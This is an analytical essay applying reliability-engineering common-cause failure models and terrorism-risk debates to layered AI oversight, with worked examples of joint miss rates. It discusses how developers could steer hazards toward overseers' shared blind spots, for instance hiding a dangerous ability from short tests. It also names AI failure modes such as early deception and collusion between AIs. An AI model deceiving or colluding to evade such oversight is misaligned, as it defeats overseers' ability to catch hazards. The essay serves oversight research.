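# Common-cause failure models and AI oversight failures caused by strategic actors

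## How common-cause failure models describe layered oversight

A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts of a system from one shared cause, as when a flood disables two backup generators in the same basement. Reliability engineers have developed models to estimate how often this happens, at first for nuclear power and later for railways, process plants and spacecraft. The most widely used, the beta-factor model, requires only one number beyond the ordinary failure rate. Analysts use these models in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), where they estimate and combine the probabilities of the events that lead to an accident.

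AI oversight has a similar structure. Before a developer releases a powerful AI system, its own staff may review it for dangerous abilities, an outside evaluator may test it, and a government institute or regulator may examine the results. Each body or procedure that could catch a dangerous system is a layer. A layer misses when it fails to detect or act on a real hazard. A joint miss is a hazard that every layer misses. The layers are redundant, in the engineering sense, if any one of them would be enough to stop the release.

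An important difference from generators is that several overseers can miss the same hazard because of someone's choice, such as a lobbying campaign, a decision to withhold unfavourable test results, or a release date that leaves no time for review. Whether common-cause failure models still give usable numbers in such cases depends on their inputs.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous system in ten. (This figure and all later figures for oversight bodies are invented.) Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one dangerous system in a thousand missed by all three.

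That product is correct only if the misses are independent. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, starts from the general rule for two failures E1 and E2:

Pr(E1 and E2) = Pr(E1 given E2) × Pr(E2)

The rule reduces to Pr(E1) × Pr(E2) only when knowing that E2 occurred does not change the probability of E1. For two overseers, this would mean that the evaluator missing a problem does not make the regulator more likely to miss it. If both worked from the same test report, the evaluator's miss is a strong reason to expect that the regulator is more likely to miss it too. Rausand calls this positive dependence and regards it as the usual case in risk analysis. Negative dependence also occurs. For example, a machine that is idle for repair stops heating and shaking its neighbour, which makes the neighbour less likely to fail.

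Engineers divide a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a part failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to several parts. Rausand observes that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Overseers might share a benchmark, a contractor, or a set of documents from the developer.

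An analyst who can name a shared cause can model it as a separate event. For instance, two pressure sensors on one pipe tap both stop measuring the pipe's pressure if solids plug the tap. Other shared causes are too numerous or too obscure to model individually, so the analyst combines them in a parameter such as β.

### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming introduced the model in 1974 for nuclear plants. He split the failure rate λ of a single part into (1−β)λ for failures that affect that part alone and βλ for failures that affect all the redundant parts together. The beta factor β is therefore the fraction of one part's failures that come from a cause shared by all the parts. It is also the conditional probability that, given one part has failed, the others have failed with it from the same cause.

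The same split works for the probability p that a layer misses a given hazard. Of that p, the amount βp comes from shared causes and (1−β)p from the layer's own mistakes. All n layers miss if the shared cause strikes, with probability βp. They also all miss if each makes its own mistake on the same hazard. Those mistakes are independent, so their probabilities do multiply, and the result is ((1−β)p)^n. Adding the two routes gives

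P(joint miss) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)^n

The equality is approximate because the sum double-counts cases in which both things happen, but this error is too small to matter when p is small.

With three layers, p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.01 and the independent part is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The joint miss probability comes to about 0.0107, more than ten times the 0.001 that independence would give. Further layers hardly help:

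| Layers | Joint miss if independent | Joint miss with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

The right-hand column cannot fall below βp, which is 0.01 here. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) makes the same point about the kind of hardware NASA uses: no amount of redundancy brings the total failure probability below that of the common-cause failures, and where these are significant, identical units beyond two or three usually add little.

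More careful work inside each layer does not help much either. If all three layers halved their independent mistakes but left the shared causes alone, the joint miss probability would drop from 0.0107 to 0.0101. Halving the probability of a shared failure instead would lower it to about 0.0057. Under this model, nearly all the possible safety gain comes from reducing the failures that the layers share.

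The beta-factor model's simplicity causes two problems. Rausand notes that lowering β while holding the total failure rate fixed raises the rate of independent failures, even though the parts are no less reliable. A variant, the C-factor model, avoids this by defining shared failures as a fraction of the independent ones. The more serious problem is that a shared cause in the beta-factor model makes either every part fail or none, so the model can't represent a cause that fools the evaluator and the regulator but not the developer's internal reviewers.

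Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, traced 20 models that descend from Fleming's. They report that Fleming's model predicts the reliability of a redundant pair well, but that for ordinary hardware with three or more redundant parts it tends to predict lower reliability than operators observe.

### Where β comes from

The direct way to estimate β is to count common-cause failures and divide by all failures. Fleming's worked example used failure records of diesel generators at American nuclear plants, with a total rate of one failure per thousand hours. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) repeats the calculation, in which the records gave β = 0.133 and hence 0.000133 common-cause failures per hour. Jones says common-cause failures are typically a tenth of all failures, so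 β = 0.1 is a reasonable starting value. The calculation would be the same for an oversight body. If investigators knew of 40 hazards that an evaluator had missed, and found that in six cases the same cause had made every other layer miss the hazard too, β for that evaluator would be 6/40, or 0.15.

Most industries lack such records because common-cause failures are rare. They usually use a checklist instead, and the best known is in IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. It has 37 questions under eight headings, including physical separation, diversity of design, staff competence and control of the environment. Each "yes" earns points in two columns, which allow for the system's automatic self-tests. For example, putting the channels of a logic unit on separate circuit boards earns 3.0 and 1.0 points, and putting them in separate cabinets earns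 2.5 and 0.5. The engineer adds up the points and reads β from a table, in which better defences give a lower value. Rausand gives the possible range as 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves.

The points come from engineering judgment and can be wrong for a particular industry. Govardhan Rao examined past safety events on railways and found that most of the common-cause failures arose from operations, whereas the checklist focuses more on design. She also reports that the train manufacturer Alstom considers the checklist's β values too high. Alstom has an interest in a lower β, which would spare it extra safety features, but the mismatch with the railway events is separate evidence. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that firms commonly start with the checklist to comply with the standard and move to other models once they have data.

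An analyst could write a similar checklist for overseers, with questions such as whether the evaluator runs its own tests or reruns the developer's, and whether the regulator's technical staff come from the firms they regulate. Although the headings carry over fairly well, the point values do not, and any β calculated from them would be guesswork until somebody compared it with a record of what overseers actually missed.

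### Causes that reach only some of the layers

The alpha-factor model deals with the all-or-nothing problem by keeping a separate parameter for each number of parts that fail together. In a group of m parts, α_k is the fraction of all failure events in which exactly k parts fail, and the estimate comes straight from counts:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of recorded events with k failures. In an invented record of 100 hazards, each missed by at least one of three similar layers, 90 were missed by only one layer, 6 by two layers from a shared cause, and 4 by all three from a shared cause. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The record contains 90 + 12 + 12 = 114 individual misses, or 38 per layer, and each layer's 38 include 4 from triple events and 4 from double events. If a layer's total miss probability is 0.1, the probability that a shared cause defeats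 all three is 0.1 × 4/38, about 0.0105. The joint miss probability rises to about 0.012 after adding the cases where a shared cause defeats two layers and the third misses independently, and the rare cases where all three miss independently. An analyst who fitted the beta-factor model to the same record, and treated all 8 of each layer's shared misses as total failures, would get β = 0.21 and a joint miss probability of 0.0215. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe this sort of overestimate for highly redundant systems.

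In the binomial failure rate model, a shared cause acts as a shock, after which each part fails independently with a fixed probability r. The number of failures per shock follows a binomial distribution, so exactly k of m parts fail with probability C(m,k) × r^k × (1−r)^(m−k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of m. A misleading benchmark score shown to three reviewers can be modeled as such a shock, because each reviewer may or may not recognize that it is misleading. With r = 0.5, all three miss the hazard in one shock out of eight, exactly two miss it in three out of eight, and nobody misses it in one out of eight. Analysts often add a separate rate for "lethal" shocks that cause every part to fail. The model needs few parameters however large the group, but shocks that cause no failures usually leave no record, so analysts have to infer the shock rate from those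 that do cause failures.

### What the models take for granted

All of these models are stochastic. They treat failures and their shared causes as chance events whose rates do not depend on the safeguards. For example, buying a second generator does not make a flood more likely. The symmetry assumptions that Rausand lists for many of the models include a version of this idea, that removing some parts does not change the failure probabilities of the rest. A strategic actor, meaning a person or organisation that chooses its acts based on what the overseers do and what it stands to gain, may well respond to a new safeguard. However, risk analysts disagree about whether a deliberate act can still count as a random event.

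The failure rates must also be stable. Fleming's 0.133 is useful for next year's generators only if they run under much the same conditions as last year's. Under the symmetry assumptions, every part has the same constant failure rate, which is doubtful for a group made up of a company's safety team, a contractor and a ministry.

Finally, estimating β and the alpha factors requires someone to record failures and trace them to their causes, because these parameters are ratios of counts. Operators test a standby generator regularly, so they discover when it does not start. When overseers jointly miss a hazard, the miss is discovered only if the hazard later becomes apparent. Undiscovered misses are one reason a β estimated from past cases can be wrong.

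### Correlated failures among AI alignment techniques

AI research has taken up the question of shared failure through defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examine shared failure among alignment techniques, the methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm. They imagine ten techniques, each with a failure probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001 if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. The beta-factor formula covers the cases in between. With β at only 0.1, the probability is about 0.01, a hundred million times the independent figure.

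Dung and Mai then took seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each. Three of the techniques train a system using feedback or supervision from human raters (RLHF), another AI system that applies written rules (RLAIF), or a supervisor weaker than the system being trained (weak-to-strong). In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed design that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one.

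| Technique | Safety cost refused | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | fails | fails | – | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | – | fails | fails | fails | fails |
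| Representation engineering | – | – | fails | – | – | – | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | – | unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | fails | – | – | – | – | – | fails |

"Emergent misalignment" means that training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many others. "Bad generalisation" means that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. The three feedback methods share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than combining three independent methods would. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because they share only bad generalisation.

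These entries are judgments, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, the text allows that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as prone to neither. They also leave out evaluations, monitoring and governance, so their layers are training methods rather than overseers, and they don't estimate β. The values from Fleming, Jones and IEC 61508 all describe machinery, so the β of 0.1 in the example of three overseers is borrowed from hardware.

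The condition in the first column differs in kind from the rest. Dung and Mai call it low willingness or capability to pay a "safety tax", meaning whatever must be given up to make a system safe, often performance. A technique with a high tax may work and still protect nobody, because developers have a reason to leave it out. Dung and Mai expect private laboratories to leave such techniques out for fear of falling behind. The two techniques that fail under this condition, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are also among those that share the fewest weaknesses with the feedback methods. A developer that omits them therefore loses two layers, and its remaining layers are more likely to fail together. The correlation between its safeguards is then partly a result of its own decision, which Dung and Mai's table lists as one more condition that may or may not hold.

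## Whether a deliberate act can be treated as a random event

Analysts of terrorism and computer security debated whether a deliberate act can be modelled as a random event long before the question came up for AI oversight.

The argument over terrorism began with a study by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), completed in 2006, of the risk from 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The study used probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed in the 1970s for nuclear plants. Richard Denning of Battelle, a research organisation that worked on the study, called the move from nuclear accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward" in slides that DHS (2008) later published. His team kept the event tree, a diagram that splits an accident into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. Some branches now stood for terrorists' decisions, such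 as which agent to use and where to strike, and intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for them.

In 2008, a National Research Council committee that DHS had asked to review the method argued that analysts should calculate the probability of an adversary's choice from what the adversary wants and can see, rather than have experts supply it. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected this and other faults.

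### The case for treating attacks like other events

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of expert probabilities. They start from a common formula for terrorism risk:

Risk = P(A) × P(S given A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S given A) is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and C is the resulting loss. Ezell and colleagues accept that P(A) is the hardest to estimate, but they regard every probability as a degree of belief based on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a pump or a terrorist group. Experts who can't give an absolute figure can often still judge which of two attacks is more likely. For example, they may judge that an attack with radioactive material from a hospital is more likely than one with a home-made nuclear device, because the hospital material is technically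 easier to use.

They also point out that estimates without numbers can be misunderstood. In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". The State Department took this to mean that the odds were fairly low. Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, had meant a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

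Ezell and colleagues deal with adaptation by updating the probabilities. The analyst estimates them given the current defences and the attackers' current aims, then estimates them again when the defences change. In oversight, an expert might put the probability that a developer withholds a bad test result at 0.2 under current rules (an invented figure), and lower it if a new law made reporting compulsory. Ezell and colleagues see no fundamental difference between this and conditioning an estimate for a natural hazard or a machine. They admit that a defender can seldom tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence, so they suggest showing decision makers the old and new estimates side by side.

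### Estimates that influence the attacker

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may act on the estimate. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the third. The ranking is self-defeating because the two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. Better experts would not help, because the attacker would apply the same rule to any ranking they produced.

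An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has little idea what would work may choose the attack that the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. In that case, a random ranking would be as accurate as the experts' ranking. The accuracy of a given list therefore depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula does not include.

The probability that an attack succeeds, P(S given A), has a similar problem because it depends partly on the attacker's patience. An attacker who waits for a 90% chance of success will succeed more often per attempt than one who settles for 50%, even against the same defences. A developer that decides when to submit a system for review has some of the same freedom to wait for better odds.

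### An attacker who can investigate first

A defender could avoid the self-defeating and self-fulfilling cases by keeping the estimates secret, so Brown and Cox's main example assumes that nothing leaks. An attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Both sides know these figures. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

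The attacker cares only about success, so a conventional analysis predicts plan B with certainty and recommends defending B. But suppose the attacker can investigate B before he acts and find out whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would, and he then attacks B. There is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail, and he then tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is

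Defending B heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Defending both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives, although B is still the more likely target and the defender's original figures were correct. The mistake was to assume that the attacker would decide using the same information as the defender.

The best defence depends on what the attacker can investigate. Brown and Cox give the attack probabilities for three cases. The figures for lives saved in the first and last rows follow from the same assumptions. In the last row, an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A.

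| Attacker can investigate | Probability he attacks A | Probability he attacks B | Lives saved by defending B | Lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Investigation matters only if it can change which option the attacker chooses. If he could learn only whether B's chance of success was 40% or 80%, and whether A's was 25% or 35%, he would choose B whatever he found, and the conventional advice would be right.

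A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't derive a single probability of attack. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Defending B leaves between 60,000 and 342,000 expected deaths across the three cases, while splitting leaves between 120,000 and 144,000, so the robust choice is to split.

One of their further conclusions, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, is true only of attempted attacks. The probability of an attempt falls from 1 to 0.72 because he sometimes finds that neither plan would work and gives up. But the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 if he can investigate nothing to 0.72 if he can investigate B or both plans.

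### Past attacks that point to the wrong target

Records of past attacks can also mislead a defender who knows less than the attacker. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has data on about 2,100 attacks of two types and can strengthen the defence against only one type. The defender sees only the last row of the table below. The attackers also know which attacks their elite members carried out.

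| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The pooled figures suggest that the defender is about four times as vulnerable to type A. Yet type B works better for elite and ordinary attackers alike. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite members nearly always chose it. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

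If the defender strengthens the defence against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. If all of them switched and the rates stayed the same, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. The 91% figure comes from only eleven attacks, so a real analyst would treat it with caution, but the example is meant only to show that such a reversal is possible.

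Records of overseers' misses could be misleading in the same way. Suppose a government institute mostly examines systems whose developers are hiding something, while an outside evaluator mostly sees cooperative developers. The institute could be better at catching both kinds of hazard and still have the higher overall miss rate. An analyst who pooled the cases would then recommend strengthening the wrong layer.

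### Why deliberate acts still need probabilities

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, had already answered a more sweeping objection, that probability has no place in security because attackers know what they are doing. They compare it with an older argument about software. Some engineers held that software failures could not be modelled with probabilities because programming faults are "systematic", meaning that the program fails every time it meets the same input in the same internal state. But the people who run the program don't know which faults it contains or when it will meet an input that triggers one, so to them the failures still come at uncertain times.

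They argue that "deliberate" similarly describes how a failure comes about but doesn't settle when the next one will occur. Because the owner of a system is unsure about the attacker, who is also unsure about the system, new kinds of intrusion are a stochastic process from the owner's point of view. Someone who calls a system "sufficiently secure" without using probabilities is still making a judgment about this uncertainty, but without showing the reasoning.

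The restriction to new kinds of intrusion matters because, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge, intruders who discover a weakness may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the later intrusions follow a different pattern. They also note that attackers control the mix of attacks a defence faces. Both points make it risky to assume that last year's rate will apply next year, although neither removes the need for probabilities.

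Their example of the internet's root name servers, the 13 servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, shows how this affects redundancy. Fires and floods at 13 distant sites are close to independent, so accidents are very unlikely to disable all the servers. An intruder who had to guess a separate password for each server would need about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. But if the intruder found one defect that gave access to all of them, the extra servers would add almost no protection. A beta factor for these servers would therefore depend on the intruder's method as well as on how the servers were built.

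### How far the two sides disagree

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The National Research Council's committee rejected DHS's expert estimates of terrorists' choices, but concluded that probability theory suits the task and that no alternative is needed. Ezell and colleagues expect probabilities to change when defences do, and they accept that game theory and other methods may be useful. Brown and Cox use probabilities throughout their own examples, but object to a fixed probability that does not account for what the opponent knows or could find out.

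Ezell and colleagues propose updating the attack probabilities after each change of defence. This does not by itself solve the two-target problem, because the attacker there learns something new while the defences stay the same. However, an expert who knew that the attacker could investigate B would estimate a 0.4 probability of attack on A and 0.6 on B, and those estimates would lead to the right defence. The example therefore supports working out the probabilities from a model of the attacker's decision, as the committee recommended.

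They disagree more deeply about cases where the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out. In letters after the article, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. They are right, but analysts can still estimate how likely the attacker is to have it. If the only possibilities are that he can investigate B or that he can investigate nothing, defending B saves more lives on average when the probability that he can investigate nothing is above 37.5%, and splitting is better below that. An analyst with good grounds for such an estimate should use it, but one who would be guessing has more reason to follow Brown and Cox and guard against the worst case.

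Brown and Cox doubt that experts have such grounds. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they say found that experts' forecasts of what other countries and political leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a military project for predicting international crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox replied that, according to the project's own evaluation, a naive model could come close to that target by relying mainly on past events. Such a model scores well because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next, but it misses every outbreak and every ending of a conflict. This evidence concerns politics and war, and experts might be better at predicting the behaviour of companies they regulate.

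Independent opinion is hard to find in this dispute. DHS attached a poll of seven risk specialists to its official reply. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add methods but not to replace the probabilistic ones. Ezell and his co-author Detlof von Winterfeldt ran the poll, and the conclusions they asked about were their own. Another co-author, Steven Bennett, managed the DHS assessment, and Brown had served on the committee that criticised it.

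In common-cause failure models, β can therefore describe deliberate acts if analysts treat it as a judgment about particular overseers under particular conditions. They then have to estimate it again whenever those conditions change. The beta-factor formula, however, keeps β the same regardless of the number of layers. In the earlier invented example, where β was 0.1, a third layer lowered the joint miss probability from 0.0181 to 0.0107. But the new overseer might prompt the developer to lobby for one weak testing standard that all three must use. If this raised β above about 0.175, the three layers would together miss more hazards than the original two did.

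### How developers and lobbyists differ from terrorists

Terrorists are an imperfect model for the people who influence AI oversight. Lobbyists and developers mostly act within the law, overseers know who they are, and the same firms return with new systems and proposals. Littlewood and Strigini describe a range of predictability, from vandalism by large crowds, where plentiful data allow forecasts, to single attacks by hostile governments, where statistical extrapolation is nearly impossible. A regulator's dealings with a few companies over many years fall between these extremes. The regulator can study how each company has behaved, but it has too few cases to estimate reliable rates, and each company is also learning about the regulator.

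Developers' motives are also more mixed than those of the attacker in Brown and Cox's example, who wants only to succeed. A developer that profits from quick approval may also lose heavily if its system later causes a disaster. Developers will often want overseers to find a hazard, and a stochastic model may describe the misses in those cases reasonably well. The objections to fixed probabilities apply mainly to contested cases, in which a strategic actor gains if overseers miss the hazard and tries to make them miss it.

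In a contested case, a developer may be better able than a terrorist to investigate before acting. In its reply to the committee, DHS (2008) objected that the proposed decision models assumed an attacker who always knew which choices would cause the most harm, when even the American government could not reliably predict the effects of a biological attack. A developer has an easier task because it has usually tested its own system before any outside overseer sees it, and it may know from earlier reviews what each overseer checks. An outside expert who estimates the chance of a joint miss usually knows less about both the system and the checks.

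## Why estimates from past failures can understate joint misses

A β calculated from past cases does not account for a developer's ability to predict what overseers will miss, so it may understate how often joint misses will occur. The estimate could also be too low if contested cases are rare in the record but cause most of the harm, if joint misses never come to light, or if developers behave differently once the rules change. Each bias depends on particular conditions, and under other conditions the estimate is too high.

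### Hazards that someone chooses

Two overseers that have no contact with each other can still miss the same hazards, because some hazards are harder to find than others. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates this with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In the extreme case, conditions are bad enough one time in ten that every pump fails, and no pump fails the rest of the time. The pair then fails as often as a single pump would.

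Eckhardt and Lee worked out the same effect for software in 1985. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain Eckhardt and Lee's model with an invented program that can receive five inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On the other four, the chance that a team's version of the program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. On average, a version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions by separate teams would fail together about 0.003% of the time. Instead, they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

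Littlewood and Strigini apply a more general form of this result to pairs of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer network for attacks. It works equally well for two overseers, A and B. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that A misses a particular hazard x, and let Q_A be the average of θ_A over all hazards, weighted by how often each occurs. With θ_B and Q_B defined in the same way for B,

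P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two miss probabilities. It is positive if B tends to miss the hazards that A tends to miss, and negative if B tends to do better where A does worse. The equation assumes that A missing a hazard does not itself make B more likely to miss it, so all the dependence comes from differences between hazards.

In the following invented record, both overseers are good at finding familiar hazards and poor at finding unfamiliar ones.

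| Hazard class | Share of past hazards | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| All | 1 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.032 |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives about 0.010, and the covariance adds about 0.022, for a joint miss rate of about 0.032. This is a good forecast as long as hazards keep arriving in the same proportions. But if a developer can choose which class of hazard goes to review and chooses the unfamiliar one, both overseers miss it 30% of the time. That is more than nine times the recorded rate, even though neither overseer's miss rate on any class of hazard has risen.

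Developers rarely intend to build a hazard, but they may have some choice over what form a known problem takes. For example, a developer that finds that removing a dangerous ability would make its system less useful could instead train the system until the ability no longer appears in short test conversations, while leaving it in place for long tasks that neither overseer examines.

The larger error in this example is in the miss rates rather than in β. Within the unfamiliar class the overseers miss independently, since their joint miss rate of 0.30 equals 0.5 × 0.6. An analyst who fitted the beta-factor formula to the whole record would get a p of 0.1 and a β of about 0.27. Raising β to its maximum of 1 would still give a joint miss rate of only 0.1, because in the formula that rate cannot exceed p. No value of β can correct the estimate if p comes from the wrong mix of hazards.

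If the developer knows where the overseers are weakest, any error in the recorded rate must be on the low side, because an average over all hazard classes can't exceed the rate in the worst class. A less well-informed developer gains less. Choosing between the two classes by coin toss would give a joint miss rate of 0.15, and wrongly choosing the familiar class would give 0.0025. In this example, the recorded rate is too low for any developer that picks the unfamiliar class more than one time in ten.

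Overseers with different weaknesses give a developer much less to exploit. Suppose A misses half of the hazards in one unusual class, B misses half of those in another, and each misses only 5% of everything else. If each unusual class makes up a tenth of all hazards, both overseers have an average miss rate of 9.5%, about the same as before. Yet they jointly miss only 0.7% of past hazards, slightly less than if their misses were independent. If a developer deliberately picks hazards from either unusual class, they jointly miss 2.5%. Littlewood and Strigini call this approach "tailored diversity" and recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, since an average can't show whether two detectors have the same weaknesses.

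Evidence from software suggests that weak spots often overlap. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of one program on a million test cases. Littlewood and colleagues recount that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Still, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some of these trios did worse than some single versions.

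*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, protect and test software, reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial common-mode failure. The paper also cites findings that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that inputs designed to fool one model tend to fool similarly structured models. If two overseers rely on similar AI models for their reviews, a hazard that gets past one may well get past the other. A β measured with older models could also be too low for newer ones, even if no developer tries to exploit the shared errors.

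### Rare cases with high stakes

In most reviews, perhaps no one has a reason to mislead the overseers. If so, a record of past misses will consist mainly of these ordinary cases and provide little evidence about cases where someone does have a reason to mislead them.

Suppose 95% of the cases in a record were ordinary, with a β of 0.05, and 5% were contested, with a β of 0.6. If each layer's miss rate is 0.1 in both groups, the pooled β is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0775. For three layers, the beta-factor formula then predicts a joint miss rate of about 0.0085. The true rate is about 0.0059 in ordinary cases and 0.060 in contested ones, so the pooled estimate is about a seventh of the true rate for contested cases.

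The estimate is still accurate for the average case, since the two true rates average 0.0086 when weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. The error matters if a joint miss does more harm in one group than in the other. If a joint miss did 50 times as much harm in a contested case as in an ordinary one, multiplying the pooled rate by the average harm would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about five. If the harm were the same in both groups, the result would be almost exactly right.

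Contested cases may involve more harm, because developers have most to gain from releasing their most capable systems, which may also be the most dangerous. But a developer's effort depends on what the release is worth to it, so it might push just as hard to release a profitable system with a minor hazard. High stakes for the developer are therefore weak evidence of greater harm unless more profitable systems also tend to be more dangerous.

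Even when all joint misses are equally harmful, a small group of cases can account for much of the risk. In the example, the contested cases are 5% of the total but produce about 35% of the joint misses.

One remedy is to estimate β separately for contested cases, but there may be too few of them. In a record of 200 misses by one layer, about ten would come from contested cases, and about six of those would be shared. With six shared misses out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for β is about 0.26 to 0.88, which corresponds to a joint miss rate between 0.026 and 0.088. This range is wide but still useful, because even its lower end is three times the pooled estimate.

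Pooling can mislead analysts of ordinary hardware too. Littlewood cites data in which β ranged from 0.07 to 0.4. With three layers and p = 0.1, that range would give joint miss rates from about 0.008 to 0.040. He also gives the example of a system that works as long as two of its three components do. To keep the system's failure probability below 0.001, designers could accept a failure probability of up to 0.018 for each component if failures were independent, but only about 0.005 with realistic common-cause failures.

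### Joint misses that never surface

A joint miss is harder to discover than a miss that another overseer catches, even if nobody conceals it. It is even harder to discover if a developer knows about the hazard and keeps quiet.

Suppose one layer has missed 200 hazards. Other layers caught 180 of them, and 20 got past every layer because of a shared cause. The true β is 20/200, or 0.1. If investigators find only five of the 20 joint misses, they know of 185 misses and calculate a β of 5/185, or 0.027. With three layers and p still at 0.1, they would predict a joint miss rate of about 0.0036 instead of 0.0107.

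More generally, if a share s of joint misses and a share t of other misses come to light, then

recorded β = sβ / (sβ + t(1−β))

In the example, s = 0.25 and t = 1. If only a quarter of the other misses had been discovered too, investigators would know of five joint misses and 45 others, and would correctly calculate β as 5/50, or 0.1. Secrecy that affects all misses equally therefore doesn't bias the estimate of β, although it makes the estimate of p too low. β is underestimated only when joint misses are less likely than other misses to be discovered.

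A clean record is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must respond correctly to about 4,600 demands in a row to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in a thousand demands. By the same reasoning, overseers would need to face about 460 real hazards without a joint miss to be 99% confident that their joint miss rate is below 1%. This assumes that any joint miss would have come to light, but that is in doubt.

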